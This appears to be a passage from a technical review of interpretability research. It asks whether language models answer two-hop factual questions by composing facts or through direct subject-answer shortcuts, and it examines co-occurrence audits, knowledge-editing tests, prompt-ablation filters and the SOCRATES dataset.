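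As a rough estimate, suppose that the relation always raises the score in some share q of prompts and that the rest split evenly between increases and decreases. Then q + (1 − q)/2 = 0.63 for the smallest model, which gives q = 0.26, so the relation seems to matter in about a quarter of prompts. The same calculation gives q = 0.52 for the largest model. The effect is much more consistent for some question types. When the question asked for the president of the country with a given anthem, the correct relation raised the score in 87% to 89% of prompts.

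The control has a weakness. The word "singer" may raise the scores of singers' names in general, including Stevie Wonder's, without the model having worked out who sang this particular song. A stricter test would ask whether changing "plagiarist" to "singer" helps Stevie Wonder more when the song is "Superstition" than when it is "Thriller". If R is the recall score for his name, the quantity of interest is

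[R(singer, Superstition) − R(plagiarist, Superstition)] − [R(singer, Thriller) − R(plagiarist, Thriller)].

A consistently positive value would be better evidence that the model combines the relation with the subject.

Even a perfect version of this control would show only that the model completes the first hop, not that it then uses the result. The TwoHopFact evidence for that use is weaker. Yang and colleagues expect a model to add up several pathways, from shallow matching of words that occur together to real multi-hop reasoning. They looked for signs of multi-hop reasoning without assuming that it mainly determines the output.

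### Interventions at the subject

The most obvious interventions for testing what a model uses cannot distinguish the two routes. For example, patching in the hidden state from "Jolene" can change the output to Carl Dean either through Dolly Parton or through a direct link from the song.

The same goes for attention knockout. Geva and colleagues found that blocking attention to the subject had a large effect even on one-hop questions.

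A patch is more useful if the two routes predict different outputs for it. For example, one could replace the state at "Imagine" with the state from a little-known Lennon song that seldom appears in text with Yoko Ono's name. A model that composes the two hops still retrieves John Lennon, so it should still answer "Yoko Ono", whereas a model that relies on a direct link should be much less likely to.

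Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, used a test of this kind on a small transformer trained from scratch on invented facts. Each question gave a subject followed by two relations. The logit lens showed strong evidence of the bridge entity at the first relation by layer 5. They replaced that hidden state with one from a different fact that led to the same bridge entity, and checked whether the model still gave the right answer. Because the answer might already have been encoded at the second relation, they also replaced the state there with one from a question that had a different answer, so the right answer had to come through the patched state at the first relation. Replacing that patch with random noise lowered performance, which confirmed that the model was not ignoring the first-relation position.

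Early in training, the model answered its two-hop training questions almost perfectly, but the replacement seldom preserved the answer. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that the model was memorising. The replacement began to preserve the answer later, as the model learned to answer two-hop questions it had not seen. Correct answers alone would not have revealed the difference. The test is harder to run cleanly on a pretrained language model, because nobody controls which names appeared together in its training text.

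### Selecting correct answers

Studying only correct answers can overrepresent questions that have a direct link. Suppose a model has a direct link for 20 of 100 questions and gets 15 of those right, and it answers 8 of the other 80 correctly by composing the two hops. Questions with a direct link then make up 20% of all questions but 65% of the correct answers (15 of 23).

These numbers are invented, but a real comparison suggests the problem isn't small. In their work on shortcuts, Yang and colleagues measured latent composability on questions chosen and scored to exclude shortcuts, and on a set with almost the same mix of question types but no such controls. Composability was about a third as high with the controls. If models composed equally often on both sets, about two-thirds of the successes on the uncontrolled set would come from shortcuts. That estimate is probably too high, because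 removing pairs of names that appear together also tends to remove famous people and places, and facts about them may be easier for models to compose.

Fame complicates this selection effect. Text about a famous song is likely to mention the singer's spouse, which creates a direct link. The model also learns more attributes of the song from such text, which makes the singer more likely to be readable at the title. It learns both single facts more thoroughly too, which helps it combine them. Biran and colleagues built their questions around the bridge entities with the most Wikidata statements, which are likely to be well known. In such a sample, a readable bridge entity and a correct answer could be correlated simply because both are more common for famous subjects.

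### What each route predicts

The table compares a composed route with a direct route in a model whose early layers also enrich the subject.

| Observation | Composed route | Direct route with enrichment | Can it tell the routes apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge entity readable at the subject in early layers | Expected | Expected for well-known subjects | No |
| Answer readable at the last token in later layers | Expected | Expected | No |
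| Bridge entity more readable with the right first relation than with another, for the same subject | Expected | Not expected | Partly: it supports a first hop but not its use |
| Output changes when the subject's state comes from an unrelated subject | Expected | Expected | No |
| Output changes when the last token cannot attend to the subject | Expected | Expected | No |
| Back-patching repairs a failed answer | Expected if the first hop came too late | Possible if the direct lookup was incomplete | No |
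| Bridge entity readable at the last token | Expected if the second hop happens there | Possible, but not needed | Weakly |
| Answer survives when the subject's state comes from another subject with the same bridge entity | Expected | Not expected unless that subject has its own link to the answer | Yes |
| Answer changes to match when only the bridge entity is replaced | Expected | Not expected | Yes |

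Most of the layer numbers in the literature come from the first two rows.

### The case for the sequential account

Defenders of the sequential account can reply that a direct route leaves some observations unexplained. If a model gets from Imagine to Yoko Ono without using John Lennon, there is no obvious reason for information about him to reappear at the last token, "is". Yet Biran and colleagues could read the bridge entity, which is Lennon in this example, at the last token in 25% to 75% of cases, depending on the model and on whether the answer was right. It first appeared there in higher layers than at the subject, which they take as further evidence of a sequence. In four of the six models, it was also readable there more often in correct cases than in failed ones, as one would expect if the model were using it. The rates were equal in LLaMA 3 70B and slightly lower for correct cases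 in LLaMA 2 13B.

This evidence is supportive, but there is another possible explanation. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found attention heads in Pythia 2.8B that carry the same attributes from the subject to the last token regardless of the relation in the prompt. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of these heads still promotes "basketball". A head that does this for songs and their performers would bring John Lennon to the last token even if the model didn't look up his spouse there.

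Replacing the bridge entity gives much better evidence that the model makes two hops. If the model has only a direct route from subject to answer, replacing John Lennon with someone else partway through the computation should not change the answer, Yoko Ono. When Yao and colleagues made such swaps, the answer usually changed to match the new entity. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) reports a similar result in a vision-language model, where changing the country components for a Canadian flag changed the answer from "Ottawa, Ontario" to "Athens, Attica". The same kind of change failed on a question about an airport code.

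Results like these are hard to explain if the model has only direct links. But a successful swap does not rule out that some correct answers came from direct links, which is all the confound requires.

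## How common are direct links in the question sets being studied?

Direct links distort the layer findings more when more of the questions have them. Researchers can't extract a list of these links from a model, so they count how often a question's subject and answer appear together in text like the models' training data. Audits of two multi-hop question sets found that the subject and answer appeared together for most questions.

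### Counting names that appear together

Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, audited 3,000 questions from MQuAKE, which Liu and colleagues later used for their layer findings. The questions are split evenly among two, three and four hops. They searched for paragraphs containing both the subject and the final answer in English Wikipedia and in a sample of about 10 billion tokens from Dolma, an open training corpus. More than two-thirds of the pairs appeared together in at least one Wikipedia paragraph. Counts in the two corpora were fairly well correlated (0.74).

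The counts range from zero to more than 35,000. One question asks for the country of citizenship of Twitter's CEO, and Twitter and the United States appear together 35,435 times in Wikipedia. Another asks for the head of state of Jerry Rivers's country, and Rivers and the answer, Donald Trump, never appear together in either corpus. Some of the high counts look doubtful. Fanta and Atlanta, where the drink's manufacturer has its headquarters, supposedly appear together 25,834 times in Wikipedia. The search for "Fanta" may also have matched "fantasy" and "fantastic".

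In their work on shortcuts, Yang and colleagues audited Compositional Celebrities, a set of 8,693 questions about the country or year in which a famous person was born. They searched Dolma for whole documents containing both names, which is a looser criterion than a shared paragraph. For 85.3% of the questions, at least one document contained both. The rate was 97.4% for calling codes, a type of question that Shalev and colleagues also used in their logit lens study. It was lowest, at 20.5%, for questions asking for the country's name in Urdu, and it reached 100% for three types, which ask for the country's capital, latitude and longitude. (The published table gives a total of 1,728 questions without co-occurrence, but its rows add up to 1,278. The 85.3% is correct.)

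A match can mean little when the answer is a latitude or longitude, because these are rounded numbers, and some document about almost any celebrity will contain the number 38. Leaving out these two types lowers the overall rate only slightly, to 83.5%. The count also misses some matches, since Yang and colleagues did not search for every alternative name and checked only one corpus.

Neither audit covers the questions that Biran and colleagues wrote, the source of most of the layer numbers. Yang and colleagues point out that the filter in that study dealt with relation–answer shortcuts but not subject–answer ones. Subjects and answers probably often appear together there as well, because Biran and colleagues built the questions around well-known bridge entities. Such co-occurrence is hard to avoid even deliberately. When Yang and colleagues built their own dataset, SOCRATES, they started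 with about 100,000 questions whose subjects and answers seemed unlikely to appear together, and about 32,000 remained after they searched 4.8 billion documents for co-occurrences.

### Neurons shared with the single facts

These counts show where a model could have learned a direct link. Ju and colleagues looked at the MLP neurons in GPT-J to find out whether co-occurrence changes the computation. If the model answers a multi-hop question by looking up each fact in turn, it should rely on many of the same neurons it uses when asked for those facts separately.

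They identified important neurons with a method called Knowledge Neurons, which raises one neuron from zero to its normal value w in 20 steps and adds up how strongly the probability P of the correct answer responds:

attribution = (w/20) × Σ ∂P(kw/20)/∂w, summed over k = 1 to 20.

A neuron counts as important if its attribution exceeds 0.2. If N_single is the set of important neurons for the single-fact questions and N_multi the set for the multi-hop question, the overlap is

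O = |N_single ∩ N_multi| / |N_single|.

A low overlap would suggest a direct route. The overlap was 2.89% for pairs that co-occurred more than ten times and 3.41% for rarer pairs.

The difference is in the expected direction but is only half a percentage point, and in both groups about 97% of the single-fact neurons are not important to the multi-hop answer. Ju and colleagues explain the low scores partly by noting that N_single covers two to four questions and so contains about ten times as many neurons as N_multi. That explanation fits if N_single pools the neurons from all the single-fact questions, but they define it as the neurons those questions share. If it is pooled, questions with more hops will tend to score lower whatever route the model takes. A different mix of two-, three- and four-hop questions among the frequent pairs could then explain the half-point difference.

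Another problem with the measure is that the last single-fact question has the same answer as the multi-hop question, so a neuron that promotes the word "Atlanta" counts as shared whichever route the model takes.

A comparison with written-out reasoning gives somewhat better evidence. When GPT-J wrote down the intermediate steps first, the gap between frequent and rare pairs shrank from 0.52 to 0.15 percentage points. It also shrank at the two other attribution thresholds that Ju and colleagues tried. A different mix of questions should affect both conditions, so direct routes could reasonably explain part of the gap, although the effect is very small.

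### Old answers after an edit

Knowledge editing, which changes a model's weights to replace a stored fact, offers a more direct test. *MQuAKE* (2023) supplies the facts to change, the answers before and after, and three wordings of each multi-hop question. In the Twitter example, the dataset lists Jack Dorsey as CEO, and the edit changes his country of citizenship to Latvia. A model that combines the two facts should now answer that the CEO is a citizen of Latvia. If the model gives Latvia as Dorsey's country of citizenship but still answers "United States" to the multi-hop question, Ju and colleagues attribute the old answer to a shortcut.

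Ju and colleagues tried three editing methods (MEND, ROME and MEMIT) on GPT-J and LLaMA 2 7B. In 14.6% to 24.1% of cases, the edited model answered every single-fact question correctly but kept the old multi-hop answer for at least one wording. They summarise this as about 20% of failures, but the percentages are shares of all edited cases. According to *Leveraging Logical Rules in Knowledge Editing* (2024), 1,907 of the 3,000 cases involve two to four edits and the other 1,093 involve one.

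The table separates frequent pairs, which co-occurred more than ten times, from the rest. Ju and colleagues report rates only for the frequent pairs and the whole set. Their percentages are consistent with 1,053 frequent pairs, so the rate for the rest can be found by subtraction. The last two columns show the results after they also erased neurons linked to the shortcuts.

| Model and editing method | Old answer, rarer pairs | Old answer, frequent pairs | Old answer, frequent pairs, after erasing | New answer, frequent pairs, before and after erasing |
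|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEND | 15.3% | 25.8% | 25.4% | 29.2%, 29.6% |
| GPT-J, ROME | 12.3% | 18.8% | 17.5% | 13.7%, 15.8% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 15.6% | 25.9% | 22.1% | 12.5%, 14.1% |
| LLaMA 2 7B, MEND | 15.5% | 31.1% | 21.5% | 25.0%, 23.8% |
| LLaMA 2 7B, ROME | 19.8% | 32.1% | 25.4% | 17.7%, 19.2% |
| LLaMA 2 7B, MEMIT | 17.5% | 29.3% | 22.1% | 17.5%, 20.1% |

Old answers were 1.5 to 2 times as common among frequent pairs, as one would expect if models had learned direct links for those pairs. But the models also kept the old answer in 12% to 20% of cases with rarer pairs, many of which never co-occurred in Wikipedia, so something besides co-occurrence seems to preserve old answers.

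One likely cause is that the edit does not reach the layers where the model uses the fact. ROME changed only layer 5 of GPT-J and layer 6 of LLaMA 2. In the Twitter question, the edited fact belongs to the second hop, and the model may not identify Dorsey until after the edited layer. It would then look up his old citizenship in a later layer and answer "United States" after composing both hops. Yao and colleagues describe this kind of failure, and *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024) found that models retrieve a fact from deeper MLP layers when it is an implicit step than when the question asks for it directly.

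Edits to the first hop can fail in a similar way. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, fine-tuned models on new facts, such as a person's change of citizenship, and then asked about the new country's head of state. The models could state the new facts at least 97% of the time. But in Qwen2.5 7B, the hidden state at the phrase describing the person's country was still closer to the old country than to the new one in 62% of questions at layer 24 of 28, about where the second hop finishes using that state. Replacing the state with the original model's representation of the new country raised accuracy to about 55%, from between 21% and 28% depending on the training method. The second lookup often worked once it had the right input, so a model can give an old answer by composing both hops through the old bridge entity. Shi used different training methods from Ju and colleagues,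 so this doesn't show how many failures in the earlier study have the same cause.

Ju and colleagues tried to remove the direct links by erasing neurons. For each frequent pair, they set to zero the neurons that were important for all three wordings of the multi-hop question. Old answers became less common in every row of the table, by 0.5 to 9.6 percentage points. If the erasure had removed a direct route and left the composed one intact, we would expect new answers to take their place. In LLaMA 2 with MEND, where old answers fell the most, new answers fell too, by 1.2 points. In the other five rows, new answers rose by at most 2.7 points. The method selects neurons that raise the probability of the original answer, and erasing those should suppress that answer whichever route the model takes to it.

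### Frequent pairs and well-known facts

Frequent pairs differ from rare ones in more than their direct links. After the edits but before any erasure, models gave the new answer 3.5 to 6.2 percentage points more often for frequent pairs than for the set as a whole. A strong link to the old answer should have made the new one less common. If models store more information about Twitter than about Jerry Rivers, they may make fewer unrelated errors and so give both the old and new answers more often.

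Training frequency seems to affect how well models learn single facts. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) measured how well a simple linear function captured the relation between two entities inside OLMo models, and found that this correlated at 0.82 with how often the two appeared together in training text. Models have probably also learned the single facts behind frequent pairs better, so comparing frequent pairs with rare ones can't isolate the effect of a direct link.

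### Changing the training text

Controlling a model's training text avoids this problem. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) used existing text to estimate how co-occurrence affects predictions of single facts, by comparing the object most often found with a subject to the next most common one. Later studies of two-hop answers changed the training text itself.

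In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on invented people, their spouses and the spouses' birth cities. The training data also included worked two-hop questions about other invented people. When the two facts about a person were in separate documents, the model learned both but answered two-hop questions about that person no better than chance. When the same facts were in one document, it answered some of these questions correctly. Since the names were invented, fame cannot explain the difference.

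Balesni and colleagues count the successes as latent two-hop reasoning, but they also speculate that reading the facts together lets the model predict the answer directly from the subject. Accuracy alone can't distinguish this direct route from two-hop reasoning.

A more detailed experiment suggests that the wording of the shared text matters. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. For half of these people, they added sentences that joined two facts. They then fine-tuned the models on two-hop questions about some of that half. The results below are for the rest of that half, whose questions the models had not seen.

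Models trained on sentences like "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford", which leave out the bridge entity, answered 54% of the two-hop questions correctly. That rose to 71% when the added text was in a structured format instead of ordinary sentences. Models trained on sentences like "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford" answered only 2% correctly. The subject and answer co-occur in both sentences, but when the text names Delia Crane, a model can learn to predict Ashford from her name, and linking Ashford to Marcus as well would do little to improve that prediction.

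No version of the added text improved performance on the half of the population that appeared only in ordinary biographies. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations for particular people instead of a general way to compose facts, which is consistent with the models having learned direct links.

The 2% figure is hard to reconcile with the success of Balesni and colleagues, whose shared documents also named the bridge entity. Their model was much larger and had already gone through ordinary pretraining, and either difference might matter. For the audits, the 2% figure implies that a raw count of shared paragraphs mixes two kinds of text. A passage that connects Twitter with the United States through Jack Dorsey may do little to create a direct link compared with one that never mentions him. Counting only passages that leave out the bridge entity would give a better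 estimate of how many questions have a usable shortcut.

### Answers without co-occurrence

Models can also answer two-hop questions when the subject and answer never appear together in a training sequence. Yang and colleagues searched every training sequence of OLMo 7B and found 110 such questions for which the model knew both single facts at some point in training and did not seem to be guessing. It answered 13 of them correctly at some point, and for 12 of those it began to do so only after learning both facts.

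This looks like composition, but a direct route may not need co-occurrence either. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, trained a one-layer model on single facts and on copying the name of each bridge entity, without any two-hop examples. Every input token adds a fixed row of scores to the output, so the scores for a two-hop question are

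W_subject + W_r1 + W_r2.

This model answered two-hop questions correctly even though it has no stage at which it could find the bridge entity and then look up a fact about it. Its row for each bridge entity favours both that entity and its answer. Training tends to produce solutions in which rows share structure, so the subject's row, which has to favour the bridge entity, comes to favour the answer as well. Lin and colleagues proved that this works when there is one first-hop relation. Accuracy fell as they increased the number of relations to nine.

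Lin and colleagues looked for the same effect in pretrained language models by fine-tuning them on single facts and then leaving the first relation out of the prompt, as in asking for the city where a novel "was born". The author's birthplace became a more likely answer, especially on questions where fine-tuning had corrected the two-hop answer. They take this as evidence of a direct link between the novel and the city. However, because "was born" applies to a person and not a novel, the model may have inferred that the prompt meant the author and composed the two facts.

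## How are shortcut questions filtered out, and what does each filter miss?

A correct answer looks the same whether the model composed two facts or used a shortcut, so researchers try to remove questions with a likely shortcut before they analyze the model's layers. They can delete part of the prompt and check whether the model still gives the answer, or search large collections of text for places where the subject and answer appear together. Both methods keep some questions that the model answers through a shortcut and discard some that it answers by composing facts.

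### Deleting part of the prompt

Biran and colleagues used a prompt-ablation filter. For the Imagine question, they ran the model on two shortened prompts, "The spouse of the performer is" and "The spouse of Imagine is". If the model completed either one with "Yoko Ono", they dropped the question for that model. They used greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable next token, so they kept the question if "Yoko Ono" was only a close second.

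Removing the song title from the prompt tests for a relation–answer shortcut, and removing "the performer of" tests for a subject–answer shortcut. Songs don't have spouses, so a model that still answers "Yoko Ono" after the second removal may be relying on a link between the song title and her name.

Given the second prompt, Yang and colleagues seem too harsh in saying that the filter does not deal with subject–answer shortcuts. It would be fairer to say that a model can have such a shortcut and still pass the test.

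### How many correct answers the filter removed

The filter kept most of the 82,020 questions, from 70,334 (86%) for LLaMA 3 70B to 74,056 (90%) for Pythia 12B. These high rates don't show that shortcuts are rare, because the filter keeps any question where the model fails on both shortened prompts, and a model that can't answer the full question will usually fail on those too. The filter may have kept more questions for Pythia 12B than for LLaMA 3 70B simply because Pythia answers fewer of them correctly.

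LLaMA 2 7B probably gets most of the remaining questions wrong. *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training* (2025) repeated the filtering with this model to prepare data for a fine-tuning experiment, without specifying whether it used the base or the chat version. The model answered both the two-hop prompt and the first hop correctly for only 6,442 of the questions that passed, which is about 9% of the 70,625 questions Biran and colleagues had left for LLaMA 2 7B. This count excludes questions where the model got the two-hop answer right but the first hop wrong, so its share of correct two-hop answers may be higher.

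For a layer study, the figure that matters is the share of correct answers that the filter removed, which Biran and colleagues do not report. For LLaMA 2 7B, they dropped 11,395 questions. Let f be the fraction of these that the model also answered correctly when it had the full prompt. Then, roughly,

share of correct answers removed = 11,395f / (11,395f + 6,442).

The filter removed 15% of the correct answers if f is 0.1, 47% if f is 0.5, and 64% if f is 1. The fraction f is probably high, because a model that can produce "Yoko Ono" from part of the prompt can usually do so from the whole prompt. So although the filter dropped only 14% of the questions for this model, it may have removed about half of the correct answers.

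The same counts give an upper bound on how often the model composes. *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training* found 2,320 questions where the model knew both single facts but failed the two-hop prompt. If the model also knew the second hop in all 6,442 successes, its latent composability would be 74% (6,442 of 8,762). The true figure is lower if the model did not know the second hop in some of those successes, which are the ones most likely to be direct answers. Requiring the model to know both facts, as Yao and colleagues did, is a simple way to remove them.

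### Direct answers that pass the test

The shortened prompts detect shortcuts that need only part of the question, but a direct route to the answer may need all of it. If a model treats "spouse of the performer of" as a single relation, deleting either the title or "the performer of" makes the lookup fail, so the question passes the filter.

Memorised questions can pass for the same reason, since deleting a few words may be enough to stop a model from recalling the answer. Balesni and colleagues tested frontier models on the questions from *Hopping Too Late*, with controls for some shortcuts, but warn that the models could still have memorised answers to two-hop questions that appear in their pretraining text.

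A direct route can also combine clues that are too weak to work alone. Suppose the song title adds 2 points to the score for "Yoko Ono", the word "performer" adds another 2, and the strongest competing answer scores 3. The model then answers "Yoko Ono" when the prompt contains both clues, but gives a different answer if either is removed. The one-layer model that Lin and colleagues trained adds up scores in this way, so some of its answers could pass a prompt-ablation filter even though it has no second hop.

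Removing the first relation also produces a strange prompt, "The spouse of Imagine is". A model might treat Imagine as a person's name or continue with a remark about the song. Even ordinary changes in wording can affect accuracy. Shi tested Qwen2.5 7B on 213 two-hop chains from MQuAKE, and the model got 51% right when it had to complete a sentence but only 40% when the prompt was a question. A wrong answer to a nonsensical prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model has no direct link.

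### Composed answers that fail it

The filter also drops questions that the model may answer by composing. Given "The spouse of Imagine is", a model might infer that the prompt means the performer, recall John Lennon and then look up his wife. In Yao and colleagues' editing experiment, the model seemed to compose on many questions that it could answer without the first relation.

A model may also work through both hops of a question whose answer it could have guessed. For example, it may complete "The country of citizenship of the performer is" with "the United States" without being told the song. The filter then drops the question for every song by an American, including songs for which the model does identify the singer and look up their nationality. The remaining questions have less predictable answers, and the model may not handle them in the same layers as the predictable ones.

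Because the filter depends on each model's own answers, it also leaves a different set of questions for each model. This makes it harder to compare layer numbers between, say, Pythia 12B and LLaMA 3 70B, since some of the difference may come from the questions.

### How SOCRATES was built

A co-occurrence filter works on text instead of the model's behaviour. Yang and colleagues combined one with three other controls to build SOCRATES.

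They first chose pairs of relations for which a writer would have little reason to mention the subject and the answer together. A performer's spouse is a poor choice, because articles about songs often discuss the singer's marriage. Birth years work better. For example, Scarlett Johansson was born in 1984, the year Jaroslav Seifert won the Nobel Prize in Literature, but an article about one would rarely mention the other.

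The next filter, a search of 4.8 billion documents, removed every question whose subject and answer appeared in the same document. This cut the set from about 100,000 questions to about 32,000.

The next control was a web search for the remaining pairs. Developers of many leading models don't publish their training text, so a pair missing from the searchable collections may still have been in a model's training data. A web search can find some pages that those collections lack.

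The last control removed answers that a model could guess. A text search cannot detect relation–answer shortcuts, because they don't depend on the subject. The finished dataset has 7,232 questions, about 7% of the number Yang and colleagues started with.

### What a text search gets wrong

Dropping every pair of entities that appears in the same document removes many harmless questions. For example, a long page about 1984 might list Johansson among the year's births and Seifert among its prizewinners. Karmim and colleagues' results suggest that such a page does little to create a direct link between the two people, because it also names the bridge entity, 1984.

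Erring in this direction makes sense for a dataset meant to exclude shortcuts. But the rule also removes many well-known subjects, for which models may compose more often.

The search also lets some shortcuts through. It can miss a pair if a document uses a nickname or is in a language that the search didn't cover, and it can't check private training data. Balesni and colleagues think that memorisation explains much, but not all, of how well models answer two-hop questions without written reasoning. But they say that filtering a pretraining corpus is so difficult that they can't draw strong conclusions about the role of memorisation.

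Even a perfect search would miss direct routes that don't come from shared documents. Lin and colleagues' small model learned such a route without seeing any subject and answer together. Names can provide another. If a person has a Finnish surname, a model might favour "Helsinki" when asked for the capital of their home country, even if no document mentions both the person and the city. It might recall Finland and then look up its capital, which would be composition of a sort, but it could also have learned a direct association between Finnish surnames and Helsinki.

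How much these misses matter depends on how often the model composes. In the invented example below, a model knows both facts for 1,000 questions. For 300 of them, it also has a direct link that gives the right answer 60% of the time. For the other 700, it can only answer by composing the two facts. The filter removes 285 of the 300 questions with direct links and no others.

| How often composition works | Filter | Direct correct answers | Composed correct answers | Share direct |
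|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | None | 180 | 560 | 24% |
| 80% | Finds 95% of links | 9 | 560 | 2% |
| 5% | None | 180 | 35 | 84% |
| 5% | Finds 95% of links | 9 | 35 | 20% |

Almost none of the correct answers that remain after filtering are direct when composition usually works, but a fifth are when it rarely works, even though the filter missed only one link in 20. Researchers who study correct answers therefore need a better filter for questions that models often get wrong.

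### Scores on filtered questions

Latent composability on SOCRATES was about a third of the rate measured without these controls, but it varied much more between types of bridge entity. The best models in 2024 reached more than 80% when the bridge entity was a country, but only about 6% when it was a year. Latent composability counts only questions for which the model knows both single facts, so the low rate for years isn't simply due to models not knowing the dates.

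One possible explanation is that models get more practice with countries. Articles about people often mention things that depend on their country, such as its language or government, so retrieving the country helps a model predict what comes next. Retrieving someone's birth year and then recalling what else happened that year is less useful. Another possibility is that the filters miss more shortcuts for countries, because a name can reveal a nationality but is little help in guessing an exact birth year. Clues from names seem unlikely to account for most of an 80% score, but they could account for some of it.

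Models have improved a good deal since 2024, so the 6% should not be taken as a limit on what current models can do. In November 2026, Shi reported that three small models, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, composed 54%, 51% and 52% of the 213 MQuAKE chains without written reasoning. These scores are far above the 2024 results on years, but they come from less strictly filtered questions. Ju and colleagues found that subjects and answers in MQuAKE often appear together, so the scores can't be compared with those on SOCRATES.

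Balesni and colleagues also saw signs that the gap between answers with and without written reasoning narrows as models get larger. This could be because larger models are better at composing or because they can memorise more of their training text, and the partial controls in this test don't separate the two explanations.

### Mostly questions about years

Filtering also changed the mix of questions. In almost all of SOCRATES, the bridge entity is a year, the type that models handled worst. The last column below gives a rough estimate of how many questions a model would answer correctly if it knew both facts for every question and composed them at the best 2024 rates, taken as 80% when the bridge entity is a country and 6% when it is a year.

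| Bridge entity | Questions in SOCRATES | Share of questions | Estimated correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 6,975 | 96.4% | 419 |
| Country | 166 | 2.3% | 133 |
| Other | 91 | 1.3% | not estimated |

At these rates, the model would answer about 8% of the year and country questions combined correctly. If the two types had equal weight, the figure would be 43%. An overall score on SOCRATES is therefore close to the score on year questions alone, and a localisation study that used all the questions would mostly describe how models process years.

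Studying only correct answers would help a little, but about three-quarters of them would still involve years. Correct answers to year questions are also the most likely to include leftover shortcuts, because composition through years rarely works. Biran and colleagues dealt with a similar imbalance by sampling at most 100 correct questions for each type of bridge entity. The same approach would work for countries in SOCRATES only if the model answered most of the 166 questions correctly. Localisation studies need models with open weights, and a smaller model might answer only a few dozen correctly.

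The prompt-ablation filter leaves enough correct answers to study, but the model may have reached an unknown share of them without two-hop reasoning. SOCRATES has far fewer obvious shortcuts, but its questions are so unevenly distributed that a layer average from it may not apply to the questions about people, songs and countries in earlier studies.

### Checking every training sequence

Yang and colleagues could check OLMo 7B more exactly by searching the sequences it was trained on, because its developers released its training data and versions of the model saved during training. A training sequence is the stretch of text that a model processes at one time. It may contain several short documents or only part of a long one, so two names in the same document don't always appear in the same sequence.

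OLMo correctly answered 13 (12%) of the 110 eligible questions, whose subjects and answers never appeared in the same training sequence. With so few questions, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 19%. The count may also overstate the model's ability, because a question counted as correct if any saved version of the model answered it correctly.

The order in which the model learned the facts and the two-hop answer is more informative. It learned the answer after both single facts in 12 of the 13 cases. If the order were random, the answer would come last a third of the time, or in about four cases. We would expect this result if the model combines the two facts, since it can't combine facts it doesn't yet know. The remaining case looks more like a lucky guess or an answer reached directly, without combining the facts.

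But the comparison with random order is a weak test, because two-hop questions are harder than single facts and a model would tend to get them right later whatever method it used. The direct route that Lin and colleagues describe also depends on the model first learning the single facts, so it would produce the same order. The OLMo results make ordinary co-occurrence an unlikely explanation for these answers, except where the training text used a different name for the subject or the answer, but they don't show that the model used the bridge entity.

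Showing that would require looking inside the model. Also, 13 questions are very few for averaging layer numbers, whereas the smallest group of correct answers in Biran and colleagues' study, for Pythia 12B, had 172.

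## Does the layer picture change when direct answers are separated from composed ones?

Filtering out suspect questions doesn't show what the model's layers were doing on them. Researchers can instead keep the answers, sort them by how the model seems to have produced them, and repeat the layer measurements on each group. Saynova and colleagues did this for single facts and found that the layer results differed between groups. For two-hop questions, researchers have sorted answers in several ways but have repeated only some of the measurements.

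### Recall, heuristics and guesses on single facts

A model can complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" either because it has stored that fact or because the name sounds Swedish. A study that keeps every correct answer will include both cases. Saynova and colleagues developed PRISM, a procedure that builds a separate set of prompts for each of four kinds of prediction, and applied it to GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B.

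The exact recall set contains questions about real and fairly popular subjects. The model's answer had to be correct and appear among its top three predictions for at least five wordings of the same fact. The set excludes answers that the model could have got from a superficial clue: words shared by the subject and the answer, personal names that suggest a place, or wording that suggests the answer whatever the subject.

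The heuristics set uses invented names, because the model can't have memorised facts about people who don't exist. Its answers were stable across wordings and matched one of the superficial clues. The guesswork set has real but obscure subjects, with answers that reached the top three for only one wording. The last set contains ordinary Wikipedia sentences whose next word isn't a fact.

The table shows what causal tracing and attention knockout found for each set in GPT-2 XL.

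| Kind of prediction | Example | States that matter most in causal tracing | Drop in probability when the last token can't attend to the subject | Drop when it can't attend to other positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" → Singapore | Middle-layer MLPs at the end of the subject | 80% | 15% to 45% |
| Heuristics | "Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of" → Ukraine | No clear position | Little or none | About 20% |
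| Guesswork | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" → Russia (wrong) | Late layers at the last token | 40% | 50% |
| Ordinary text | "Nara also enjoyed success in" → the | Late layers at the last token | 7% | 50% |

Meng and colleagues found a peak in the middle-layer MLPs at the subject, but it appears clearly only in exact recall. The tracing results for the two Llama 2 models support the same conclusions.

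The knockout results may also explain why Geva and colleagues found that blocking attention to the subject cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. An equal mix of exact recall (an 80% drop) and guesswork (a 40% drop) would give that figure, and Saynova and colleagues suggest that the earlier results averaged over these two kinds of prediction.

In the heuristics set, blocking attention to the subject raised the probability of the answer when the clue was the wording of the prompt, but lowered it slightly when the clue was a personal name. The prompt-wording cases are the single-fact version of a relation–answer shortcut, and their result fits the idea that the model isn't using the subject.

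### Why the peak survives in a mixture

Saynova and colleagues reproduced the peak in a pooled sample of 330 exact recall prompts, 340 heuristics prompts and 330 guesswork prompts, so two-thirds of the sample came from groups that don't show the peak on their own.

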